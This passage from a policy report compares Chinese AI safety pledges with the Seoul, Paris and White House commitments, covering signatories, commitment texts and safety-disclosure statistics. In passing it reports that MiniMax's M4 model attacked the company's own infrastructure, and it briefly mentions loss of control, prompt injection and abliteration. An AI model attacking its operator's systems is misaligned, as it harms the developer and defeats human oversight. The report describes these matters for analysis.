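| Baidu | Beijing Baidu Network Technology | Large-model developer |
| ByteDance, through its cloud unit | Beijing Volcano Engine Technology | Large-model developer |
| DeepSeek | Beijing DeepQuest AI Basic Technology Research | Large-model developer |
| Huawei | Huawei Technologies | Large-model developer |
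| iFlytek | iFlytek | Large-model developer |
| MiniMax | Shanghai Xiyu Technology | Large-model developer |
| Tencent | Shenzhen Tencent Computer Systems | Large-model developer |
| Zhipu AI | Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology | Large-model developer |
| 01.AI | Beijing Zero One Everything Technology | Large-model developer |
| China Mobile | China Mobile Communications Group | Telecoms operator |
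| China Telecom, through its AI unit | China Telecom Artificial Intelligence Technology | Telecoms operator |
| 360 | 360 Security Technology | Security software |
| Megvii | Beijing Megvii Technology | Computer vision |
| SenseTime | Shanghai SenseTime Intelligent Technology | Computer vision |
| 4Paradigm | Fourth Paradigm (Beijing) Technology | Enterprise software |

The grouping is rough, since Ant, Huawei and iFlytek train large models alongside much bigger businesses in payments, telecoms equipment and speech technology. SenseTime made its name in facial recognition but also has large models. China Mobile has its own model family, Jiutian, but CAICT reports that its Fujian branch used Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models alongside Jiutian in a network-security system it built. For a telecoms operator, much of the pledge is about using AI safely rather than building it.

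Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud services company, signed the commitments, but it is unclear whether its signature binds the ByteDance researchers who train the Doubao and Seed models. Most analysts would count ByteDance as a signatory, which is reasonable, though the name "ByteDance" does not appear on the list.

If ByteDance counts, the first list included seven of the nine leading developers in the SemiAnalysis study, all but Moonshot AI and StepFun. Those seven were less than half of the 17 names on the list.

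Whether a company signed had little to do with how openly its leaders talked about danger. In June 2024, the chief executives of four start-ups, Baichuan Intelligence, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI and ModelBest, discussed AI safety at a conference in Beijing. Concordia AI records that Baichuan's chief executive compared artificial general intelligence to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction, and that Moonshot's raised the possibility of a model with its own intentions. Of the four, only Zhipu AI signed the commitments in December. The other three may have objected to something in the text, or CAICT may not have asked them to sign.

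The AGORA copy describes the 17 as the "first companies to sign", and more have signed since. CAICT gives a total of 22 by January 2026 but doesn't name the five newcomers. At least one had probably joined by July 2025, when 18 companies published accounts of their safety practices under the pledge. Many people still use the old figure. According to China Daily, the International AI Safety Report 2026, a survey of the field by an international group of experts, refers to 17 companies. The AIIA roster has the same problem as the Seoul one, but worse, because the British government publishes the names of the companies that joined late.

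### Side by side with the Seoul commitments

| Subject | Seoul commitments (May 2024) | AIIA commitments (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Frontier models | AI models in general, with extra testing for large ones |
| Red-teaming | Yes, with outsiders taking part | Yes, before each release or update |
| Internal responsibility | People and money for the task | A named leader and specialised teams |
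| Transparency | Yes, with exceptions for commercial secrets and for details that would increase risk | Yes, through model documents or service agreements |
| Risk thresholds | Yes, for severe risks | "Realistic safety risk baselines", with no definition |
| Promise to halt | Yes, if risks stay above the thresholds | None |
| Published safety framework | Yes, by February 2025 | None |
| Training and user data | No detailed duties | Encryption, access controls and defences against poisoning |
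| Infrastructure | Protection of unreleased weights | Monitoring, penetration tests and incident plans |
| Open-source releases | No separate rule | "Appropriate safety measures" |

The two texts overlap most on practices that a well-run company would follow even if it had signed nothing, such as testing its models, putting somebody in charge and telling customers about known limits. The Chinese text is more detailed on data and infrastructure, which matters because data leaks and badly configured servers already harm people. It also applies to companies far from the frontier, which a pledge about frontier models does not.

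The Seoul text includes a rule for when to stop developing or deploying a model, and the Chinese text has no such rule. Suppose a company finds in testing that its new model can plan an attack on a power grid and that no safeguard reliably prevents this. A Seoul signatory that treats this as an intolerable risk has promised not to develop or deploy the model. An AIIA signatory fulfills Commitment II by running the test. It should then follow its own process for reducing risks and disclose those that remain, but it can release the model without breaking its commitments.

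The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio particularly welcomed the promise to halt when companies signed at Seoul, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, though he also thought that formal regulation would have to back it up. CAICT omits this promise from its one-sentence summary of the Seoul commitments, in which the signatories promise to develop AI responsibly and to finish specified tests before release. That summary would describe the Chinese pledge equally well.

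The companies haven't promised to set baselines for severe risks in particular, to publish their baselines, or to withhold a model that fails to meet them. A company could still choose to use its baselines as thresholds, for example by setting one for cyberattacks and never releasing a model that failed to meet it.

### Does the pledge signal convergence?

Singer, writing a month after the signing, saw the pledge as a sign that Chinese and Western companies were converging. Some of its wording is identical to that of the Seoul commitments, which Singer thinks directly inspired it. That would fit Chinese policy, which often launches a domestic version of an international project, in the Communist Party's vocabulary, before joining the international one. An idea with Chinese roots has more lasting legitimacy at home. In 2023, China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before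 it signed the Bletchley Declaration, the joint statement from the first AI safety summit. Companies that had signed the domestic pledge might likewise go on to sign the Seoul commitments.

Two of them, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined the Seoul list within seven weeks. The other 14 have not, and there is no sign that they will soon. The comparison with Bletchley was loose, because a government that has decided to sign a declaration only has to send a minister, whereas each of these companies would have to publish its own safety framework.

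Domestic policy also partly explains the resemblance. In July 2024, the party's Central Committee called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI" at a meeting that sets national priorities roughly every five years. A national AI law was still a distant prospect, according to Concordia AI, but MIIT's institute could produce a pledge within months. Much of the pledge's wording may have come from the Seoul text, while the reason to act came from the party. If so, the pledge is weaker evidence that Chinese companies wanted to join an international consensus.

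Singer also predicted that the pledge might foreshadow regulation. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups under CAICT officials drew up recommendations and a joint pledge on self-discipline. These became the basis of China's rules on deepfakes and on recommendation algorithms, which decide what an app shows its users. This is a good precedent, but only one. Judging how strongly it supports the prediction would also require knowing how many of the alliance's recommendations never became law.

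What has happened since gives the prediction some support:

- In the same month as the pledge, MIIT set up a committee on AI standards with a working group on safety. By March 2025 it had a draft plan for standards on governance, infrastructure, data and model security, among other things, Concordia AI reports. Those four subjects correspond closely to the first four commitments. MIIT's committee published a guide to safety governance standards that July.
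- In April 2026, MIIT and nine other bodies issued rules that oblige companies, universities and research institutes to set up AI ethics committees to review their projects, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. This resembles the promise in Commitment I to set up safety teams, except that it is compulsory.

Neither development proves that the pledge had any effect. Ethics review was already a separate strand of Chinese AI policy in 2024, so the committees might have been created anyway, and standards bodies tend to divide the subject in similar ways. Still, the same ministry took up much the same subjects within 16 months, which is roughly what one would expect from Singer's argument.

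The missing thresholds weaken the claim of convergence more than the claim about regulation, because the companies have converged on how to look for danger but not on what to do when they find it. Singer recognises the gap and suggests that redlines would have sent the wrong signal. China wants AI to boost its economy, and after a harsh crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic, the government did not want to appear to be overregulating again. If that is right, the drafters adopted the parts of the Seoul text that placed little burden on companies and left out the one that might some day force them to give up a product.

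China's registration system lets regulators block a chatbot before it reaches the public, but they use this power mainly to police content. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of China's main AI conference, finds that the authorities are still concerned primarily with information security and politically sensitive material, rather than with catastrophic misuse or loss of control. This weakens the argument that the state's veto makes a developer's promise to halt unnecessary, because a model could pass every question about politics and still be very good at breaking into a bank's computers.

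CAICT seems more open to thresholds than the pledge it drafted suggests. When it asked the signatories for details in early 2025, it cited the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic and encouraged companies to share how they evaluate risk. A revised text in July 2025 gave frontier risks more prominence. In its January 2026 report, CAICT advises developers to set explicit criteria for how much frontier risk they will accept and to let those criteria shape their business plans. This advice is close to what the Seoul signatories promised, but AIIA signatories do not have to follow it.

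If a Chinese pledge does include thresholds, they will probably cover misuse first. Asia Society expects proposals about AI escaping human control to make little progress in China, and sees better prospects for joint work against people who would use AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks.

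## Chinese follow-up in 2025 and 2026: a revised text, company disclosures and new pledges

On 26 July 2025, seven months after the first 17 companies signed the AIIA commitments, CAICT led the release of a revised text. It has seven commitments instead of six and adds a promise to prevent the misuse of advanced AI. The revised text appeared under the name of a different organisation, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), and without a list of signatories. People have since disagreed about whether DeepSeek took part.

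### What CnAISDA is

CnAISDA is a network of Chinese institutions. Its leaders launched it in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris summit and present it as China's counterpart to the government-backed AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries.

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the institute as more of a coalition than an agency. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Lab and two research bodies under MIIT, one of which is CAICT. This arrangement spares the government from choosing among institutions that all claim expertise in AI safety. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award for computing.

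In autumn 2025 the organisation had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website, according to AI Frontiers, and its official address and phone number were at Tsinghua. Its relationship with the government is ambiguous, although an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, has publicly confirmed its official backing.

CnAISDA's main job is to represent China in international discussions. Unlike the British and American institutes, which test companies' models, it leaves testing to members such as CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab. This surprised some observers, many of whom had expected the Communist Party's 2024 call for an AI safety oversight system to lead to a Chinese institute that would evaluate frontier models at home.

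CnAISDA's members are universities, state-backed research centres and ministry institutes, so its membership does not show which companies train frontier models. Because CnAISDA has no regulatory powers, a company that ignores one of its texts has less to fear from it than from CAICT, which also sets standards and evaluates models.

### What changed in the text

CAICT president Yu Xiaohui presented the new text at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, together with representatives of Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Lab and the other MIIT institute. CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) explicitly builds on the AIIA commitments. Its first five promises, on safety teams, testing, data, infrastructure and transparency, cover the same topics as those commitments.

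| Subject | December 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Issued by | The AIIA | Members of CnAISDA, led by CAICT |
| Companies named | 17 | None |
| Frontier research (Commitment VI) | Study the risks of agents and embodied AI, including "uncontrollable elements" | Assess the misuse of AI in "frontier fields" and prevent it in high-risk settings |
| International cooperation (Commitment VII) | No such commitment | Join global discussions and share methods for finding and reducing risks |
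| Risk thresholds for severe harm | None | None |
| Promise to halt | None | None |

Under the revised Commitment VI, companies promise to prevent misuse, which is stronger than their 2024 promise only to study frontier risks. But the drafters don't say which fields are "frontier" or which settings are high-risk. They may have meant biological weapons and cyberattacks. A company could just as well take the words to mean a medical chatbot that a patient uses to obtain the wrong drugs.

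The commitment no longer mentions agents or "uncontrollable elements". The new wording addresses people who use AI to do harm, not systems that act against their operators' wishes. A company that adopted the July text but did no research on loss of control could make a good case that it had kept its word.

The organizations involved in the text knew about the wider problem. CnAISDA's founding document, only five months older, calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. Around the time of the Shanghai conference, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI released an analysis of Chinese and foreign models alongside their risk-management framework. The lab used testing software from Britain's AI safety institute for the analysis.

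The drafters may have left loss of control out of the companies' pledge because companies are supposed to follow it. The founding document's call for thresholds may have been easier to include because it was addressed to foreign governments and institutes and placed no burden on Chinese companies. Loss of control is also harder to test for than misuse, and CAICT may have wanted promises it could check. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

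CAICT's testing had narrowed in a similar way. Its first AI safety benchmark, from April 2024, included questions on "appeal for power" and hostility to humanity. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* observes that the quarterly updates had become noticeably narrower by mid-2025. That could simply be because short updates take less work to produce. CAICT still had some interest in frontier risks, since it advised developers in January 2026 to decide how much of such risk they would accept.

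In the new Commitment VII, companies agree to take part in international discussions of AI safety and exchange good practices, and to support public education and training in AI skills. The commitment suits CnAISDA's diplomatic role. The English version of the preamble describes self-discipline as a basis for winning the trust of "the international community", while the Chinese version refers only to the trust of society.

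This commitment is easy to meet because the text sets no minimum. A company could arguably fulfill both parts by sending a speaker to a conference and running a course for schoolteachers. A stricter reading would require companies to share their risk assessments with foreign counterparts.

Before the conference, Singer and colleagues had called it an early test of CnAISDA's influence within China and were watching, among other things, for whether concrete commitments would follow. A text followed quickly, but most of its concrete parts were already seven months old.

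### Was DeepSeek missing from a second round?

Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote in an October 2025 article for AI Frontiers that some key companies, notably DeepSeek, were "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments". If they are right, the withdrawal of DeepSeek, then China's best-known AI developer, would have weakened the domestic roster just as the drafters were giving more attention to frontier risks.

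A reader called the article misleading in a published comment. The reader said the supposed second round was the AIIA's plan for future work, so no company had signed it yet. The reader added that DeepSeek and other large companies had disclosed that July how they were carrying out the original commitments, and linked to a CAICT web page about them.

CnAISDA's text names no companies, so DeepSeek's absence from it does not set DeepSeek apart from Alibaba or Tencent. The preamble attributes the initiative to the network's members, and the people who presented it came from research institutions.

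In its announcement, CAICT said it planned to work with "signing companies" on disclosure and testing. The phrase might mean the companies that had already signed in December 2024 or those that CAICT hoped would sign the new text, so it isn't evidence that anyone signed on the day. The total of 22 signatories that CAICT gave in January 2026 also looks like a running count for a single pledge, with no separate roster for the revision.

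The July text is a set of promises in the same form as the original, and its authors say they will treat it as a code of conduct. "Work plan" is a poor description of it, because a work plan would list tasks and dates. The plan for future work is a sentence in CAICT's announcement.

Elmgren, Singer and Guest drew on dozens of interviews for their paper on CnAISDA, and somebody at the conference could have told them which companies supported the revision and which declined. But the article doesn't list the companies or cite a source for the claim, so nobody else can check it.

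Eighteen companies published accounts of their safety practices under the pledge in July 2025. DeepSeek was plausibly one of them, but the number alone doesn't prove it. The pledge had at most 22 signatories at the time, so up to four may not have reported, and DeepSeek could have been among them.

If DeepSeek did report, it was still taking part in the original pledge seven months after signing. But it could have described its safety team to CAICT under the old text in early July and still withheld its support from the new text later that month, perhaps because of doubts about the revised Commitment VI. The two sides could therefore both be partly right.

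For now, the safest way to record DeepSeek is as a signatory of the AIIA commitments, with no evidence that it has withdrawn and no known position on the revision. Treating the July text as a second roster would be a mistake, because it would mean either counting the original signatories twice or marking all of them as missing.

### Accounts of practice and results of tests

The July accounts grew out of CAICT's request in early 2025 for information about the signatories' safety teams and test datasets. They are some evidence that the pledge was more than ceremonial, because companies had to do something after signing it. But a company can describe its safety practices without disclosing test results. For example, it can say that it has a 30-person red team without revealing whether the team could get its latest model to explain how to make a nerve agent.

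CAICT has at least some version of many of the missing results. At the end of 2024, it tested nine multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, and seven language models against attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. It didn't link the scores to particular companies, nor did it do so for most of its later tests of 15 models from Alibaba, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek.

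According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT works with the AIIA to persuade companies to take part in these tests. Anonymity may well make them willing, since a company has less to lose from submitting a weak model if its name won't appear beside a bad score. This is reasonable if the aim is to help developers find problems, but it does little for customers or foreign governments who want to know whether a specific model is safe.

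### SemiAnalysis's count of 857 releases

SemiAnalysis, the research firm whose nine companies are this report's reference list for China, measured how much of this information reaches the public. Its study covered 857 models that the nine developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. For each one, the firm checked whether it could match a published safety result to that specific model, and whether the result was available by launch. The published totals, which China Economic Review takes from a Reuters report, fall into four groups.

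| What the researchers found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |
| Some disclosure, but no result matched to the model | 13 | 1.5% |
| A matched result, but only after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| A matched result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |

The two middle rows are calculated by subtraction. The last two rows add up to the 31 releases (3.6%) that had a matched result at any time. A company's general statement that it tests all its models would not have been enough for a match, because nobody could connect it to the performance of a particular model.

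Timing matters most for open-weight models, because a company can't recall them if a worrying result comes out after launch. In about one case in 95 on this measure, outsiders could have seen a safety result before deciding whether to use a new model.

The 857 releases average about 95 per developer. That is far more than the number of flagship models any of these companies has produced, so the total must include many smaller versions and specialised variants. A model small enough to run on a phone counts as much as a company's most powerful system. If developers concentrate their published testing on their strongest models, the 3.6% figure understates how much the public knows about the models that could do the most harm. Checking this would require a separate count of flagship models.

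The count doesn't include private testing. Some private testing certainly takes place, because Chinese developers must test public chatbots before registering them, so the count doesn't show that developers released 813 models without testing them. The required tests are mostly about content, and passing them doesn't prove that a model is safe in other respects.

CAICT's anonymised tests would have made little difference even if it had published every score with a name. If none of the 15 models it reported on in July 2025 were among SemiAnalysis's 31, adding them would bring the total to 46, or 5.4% of releases.

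### Did the companies break their pledge?

SemiAnalysis's figures alone are not enough to answer this, because about four of the nearly six years they cover came before the developers signed any commitments.

A rough check using the totals shows that publication almost certainly remained rare after the pledge. The most favourable assumption for the companies is that all 31 matched results belonged to models released after the signing. In that case, if 500 of the 857 releases also came after the signing, the rate for that period would be 6.2%. The rate could reach 50% only if the nine companies released no more than 62 models between them in almost 21 months, or about seven each. That is hard to believe, because they averaged 95 each over the whole period and the industry was growing fast.

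Even that would not amount to a breach. Signatories promised to test each model before release, but they never promised to publish the results.

A better test of the pledge's influence would compare each company's publication rate before and after it signed. Moonshot AI and StepFun, which were not among the first 17 signatories, could serve as a comparison group. If the rate rose among the seven signatories and stayed flat at the other two, the pledge might explain part of the increase. If it rose in both groups, another cause would be more likely, such as foreign customers asking for evidence. The result would still be tentative, because the comparison group has only two companies and CAICT has not named five later signatories.

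The pooled figure also doesn't show how the nine companies differ. The Future of Life Institute rates Z.ai as more transparent than its Chinese peers, and one or two companies may account for a large share of the 31 results. The count stops in mid-September 2026, so it excludes MiniMax's unusually frank December account of how M4 had attacked the company's own systems.

### Two pledges on agents

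Chinese companies signed at least two more pledges in 2026, both about AI agents. Either list of signatories could easily be mistaken for an updated AIIA roster because many of the names are the same.

The first came from the China Internet Association, an industry body, which released a pact in July on how AI agents collect, process and use personal data, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). An agent that books a trip, for example, may need the traveler's passport number, calendar and bank card. Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud unit, were among the first signatories, along with 27 other internet companies.

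The second pledge came in November at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. CAICT led 20 founding organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). They agreed on eight measures and accepted oversight by industry associations and the public. Some measures concern security, internal governance and users' rights. Others are meant to help the industry grow, for example by making different companies' agents work together and bringing agents into factories.

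These pledges again cover agents, a subject CAICT had dropped from Commitment VI in 2025. Under the original commitment, companies would investigate how agents might be uncontrollable. The closest equivalents in the Wuzhen pact are the measures on trust and governance, which could cover an agent that ignores its instructions but don't specifically mention that danger.

Neither list is a good guide to who trains frontier models, because a company can build an agent without training a model. A bank could download one of DeepSeek's open-weight models, connect it to customer accounts and let it make payments. The bank would then have good reason to sign a pledge about agents and personal data. A developer that sells access to its model but doesn't build agents might see no reason to sign.

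Four of the 31 companies in the July pact are known to be on SemiAnalysis's list of nine, if Volcano Engine counts as ByteDance. Even if the other five were all among the unnamed signatories, the nine would make up only 29% of the roster. At Wuzhen, they could make up at most 45% of the 20 founding organisations, one of which, CAICT, is not a company.

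## International rosters since Seoul and the missing Chinese names

No Chinese developer was among the first signatories of the two company pledges that Western leaders organised in autumn 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Neither list is a good test of what Chinese companies were willing to promise, because only American companies signed at the White House and the Paris list is also missing Google and Meta. The absence of Chinese companies is therefore weak evidence of a retreat from the Seoul commitments, which Zhipu AI signed in 2024 and MiniMax and 01.AI signed in February 2025.

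### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the talks behind the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. About 50 people took part (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*), including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion, but neither the United States nor China signed.

Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the French version of the call, cites the Seoul commitments as part of the groundwork for cooperation. The Dutch version, Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), has a slightly different title, so a reader could easily take it for a separate pledge.

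Developers of frontier models make several promises in the text:

- They disclose what their models can do, where they fall short and what risks are known.
- They support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".
- They build ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use.
- They work on a clear governance structure with independent oversight.

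Governments, researchers and developers also agree to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format. That would probably be the biggest change for Chinese developers, since SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 of their 857 models.

Little else in the text looks like an obstacle to a Chinese signature. The shutdown promise covers only models within a developer's control, which excludes copies that other people have downloaded. The text calls for developers to address abliteration, a technique for altering a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests, while keeping the benefits of open weights. Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, which both publish open-weight models, signed. The safety standards are those that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, so a company in Hangzhou could presumably follow Beijing's. The Paris Call has no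 shared risk limits, as Stanciuc notes.

Incident reporting might be more awkward. The signatories support timely information-sharing among companies and governments about serious cyber incidents and failures of control. They seem to have in mind events like the one at MiniMax, whose M4 attacked the company's own infrastructure. A Chinese company might hesitate to report such an incident to a foreign government. But the text only recognises the value of better reporting arrangements, and doesn't oblige a company to report to any particular country.

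The official lists of signatories differ slightly. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Sakana AI, Synthesia, Domyn and Black Forest Labs). The Dutch copy, dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out Sakana AI, a Japanese developer.

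The three extra countries may have endorsed the statement later, since the Canadian page describes it as open to new endorsements. Sakana AI's absence is harder to explain. The company may have withdrawn, or someone may have copied the list wrongly. The statement has nine or ten corporate signatories, depending on which government's website is used, and none of them is Chinese.

Several of the ten are not frontier developers in the usual sense. Hugging Face mainly runs a website where other people share models, Synthesia makes videos with artificial presenters, and Black Forest Labs is best known for image generation. So a Chinese company would not have needed one of the world's best language models to fit in.

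### The White House accord

President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) names the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The title is misleading because superintelligence technically means a system far more capable than people, whereas "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. He ordered federal agencies to use the name on the same day.

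The accord sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
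4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

The outside audit goes further than anything in the AIIA commitments, but the accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising industry self-regulation. In a similar account, The Beijing News, relaying a report by the state broadcaster, listed the six signatories and the four layers and noted that the accord had no mechanism for punishing a company that broke its commitments.

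The four layers could apply to any frontier developer, and Alibaba could set up the same board committee. But the signing was an American event. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Trump hosted representatives of the major US AI companies that day. The absence of DeepSeek and Moonshot AI therefore does not show whether either would have accepted the terms. Amazon and Microsoft, both American and on the Seoul list, also did not sign.

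### The European code and the Finnish declaration

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is closer to law than either of these pledges. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last meant for developers of the most powerful models. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act, but has to show that it does so by other means.

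The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had publicly refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty. The list included no Chinese developers, although companies can join later.

The code is a useful comparison because any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU can sign it without a summit invitation, wherever the developer is based. But a developer might decline for reasons other than safety. It might accept the safety chapter but object to the one on copyright, or do too little business in Europe to care. The AI Act also exempts many open-weight models from some of its paperwork, so their developers have less to gain from the code.

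The Paris text also refers to a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", very probably the declaration that the office of Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, issued on 21 September 2026. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, the leaders of more than 20 countries and the president of the European Commission joined it. They asked for safety tests before deployment, independent evaluations, more openness from companies and stronger international cooperation, and suggested looking into an international oversight mechanism.

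China did not sign at the launch, nor did the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, India, South Korea or France. The signatories were political leaders, so DeepSeek's absence means as little as OpenAI's. A country's absence may not mean much either, since France organised the Paris Call on much the same subject seven weeks later.

### How much an absence reveals

Western developers miss lists too. The table covers the three later rosters that companies could sign, alongside the Seoul list.

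| Company | Seoul | EU code (August 2025) | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| xAI | Yes | Safety chapter only | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | No |
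| Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI | Yes | No | No | No |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent | No | No | No | No |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed all four pledges. Google signed every one except Paris, so its absence there can hardly mean it objects to safety pledges in general. It may have disliked something about the text or the event, or its lawyers may have needed more time. A Chinese company may be absent for the same reasons, which are harder to rule out because so few Chinese developers have signed pledges abroad.

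The more likely a willing company was to appear on the list, the more strongly a company's absence suggests that it was unwilling to sign. Suppose an analyst initially thinks a company is equally likely to be willing or unwilling to sign, and that an unwilling company never signs.

- If four in five willing companies would have made it onto the list, the company's absence cuts the probability that it was willing from 50% to about 17% (0.2 divided by 1.2).
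- If the organiser invited so few companies that only one in five willing ones would have made it, the probability falls only to about 44% (0.8 divided by 1.8).
- If the company had no way to sign, the probability stays at 50%.

These numbers are invented, but the same ordering applies to the real lists. For Chinese companies, the White House accord and the Finnish declaration fit the last case. The Paris Call is probably closer to the middle case, because nobody has published the guest list and the call was less than four weeks old in early December. By comparison, MiniMax and 01.AI took almost nine months to join the Seoul list.

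A Chinese developer's absence from the EU code is more informative, at least if the company does substantial business in Europe. Absence from the Seoul roster is probably the most informative, because the organisers are known to have approached Chinese developers other than Zhipu AI.

### DeepSeek and Moonshot AI at the Security Council

A company can take part in international discussions of AI risk without signing anything. In September 2026, two Chinese developers that are not on the Seoul list seemed about to do so at the United Nations.

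France, which held the Security Council presidency that month, called a high-level meeting on AI and international security for 23 September. The day before, *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks this week* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Reuters report, based on two sources, that DeepSeek would join OpenAI and Anthropic in briefing the Council. On the day of the meeting, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026), also citing Reuters, reported that Moonshot AI had been invited too. A Chinese economist whom Zhang interviewed saw the invitation as recognition that AI governance needs every major technology player.

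Chinese companies apparently did not speak at the UN Security Council meeting. Xinhua's Chinese-language report names four invited speakers: the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. It then describes what "all four" believed, which implies that there was no fifth. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face as the companies that addressed the Council. Xinhua is China's state news agency and would have had good reason to mention a Chinese company that had briefed the Council.

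Neither account explains what happened. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI may have declined, or attended without speaking, or the plan may never have been firm. The advance reports are therefore evidence that somebody wanted the two companies there, but not that either company was keen to discuss AI risk in public. Writers who cite the episode as an example of Chinese developers briefing the UN are probably relying on articles published before the meeting.

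At the meeting, the American executives asked for measures that would be hard to achieve without China. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Altman called for common standards for measuring frontier models' capabilities and risks. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to verify one another's claims. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for giving development and safety equal weight. His statement gave the Chinese government's position, which is no substitute for an account from DeepSeek or Moonshot AI of how it tests its own models.

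### Possible reasons for the missing names

Trump's choice of invitees and his politics are enough to explain why no Chinese developers signed the White House accord. He brought in American companies, and three days later The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he refused to cooperate with Beijing on the issue. It seems unlikely that he would have asked a Chinese company such as Alibaba to sign that week.

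French politics is a much weaker explanation for the Paris list. France had chaired the Security Council meeting at which DeepSeek and Moonshot AI were due to speak, so its government was apparently comfortable appearing alongside Chinese developers in September. That doesn't show that it invited any of them to Paris in November. The published copies of the Paris Call list who signed, not who was invited, and Macron described the corporate guests only as leaders of the largest AI laboratories. France may not have invited the Chinese developers, or they may have quietly declined.

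The best evidence of Chinese companies turning down a foreign pledge still comes from Seoul, but even there they may not have refused outright. A company might have liked the text but wanted Beijing's approval first, or its management might not have decided in time.

Chinese developers may also prefer instruments that their own government supports, and the circumstantial evidence for this is reasonable. Far more of them signed the AIIA commitments than the Seoul ones. Zhang reports that in September 2026 a foreign ministry spokesperson described the UN as the main channel for global AI governance, which would make a declaration by a few Western governments seem secondary. The day before that statement, Chinese authorities had published the third version of their own AI safety governance framework.

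But the spokesperson was describing state policy, which companies don't always follow closely. Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI signed both the domestic and Seoul lists, so signing one didn't rule out signing the other. Moonshot AI was not among the first signatories of either, which a preference for domestic pledges can't explain. And if deference to the UN were the main reason, the Security Council should have been the easiest international venue for DeepSeek and Moonshot AI to appear at.

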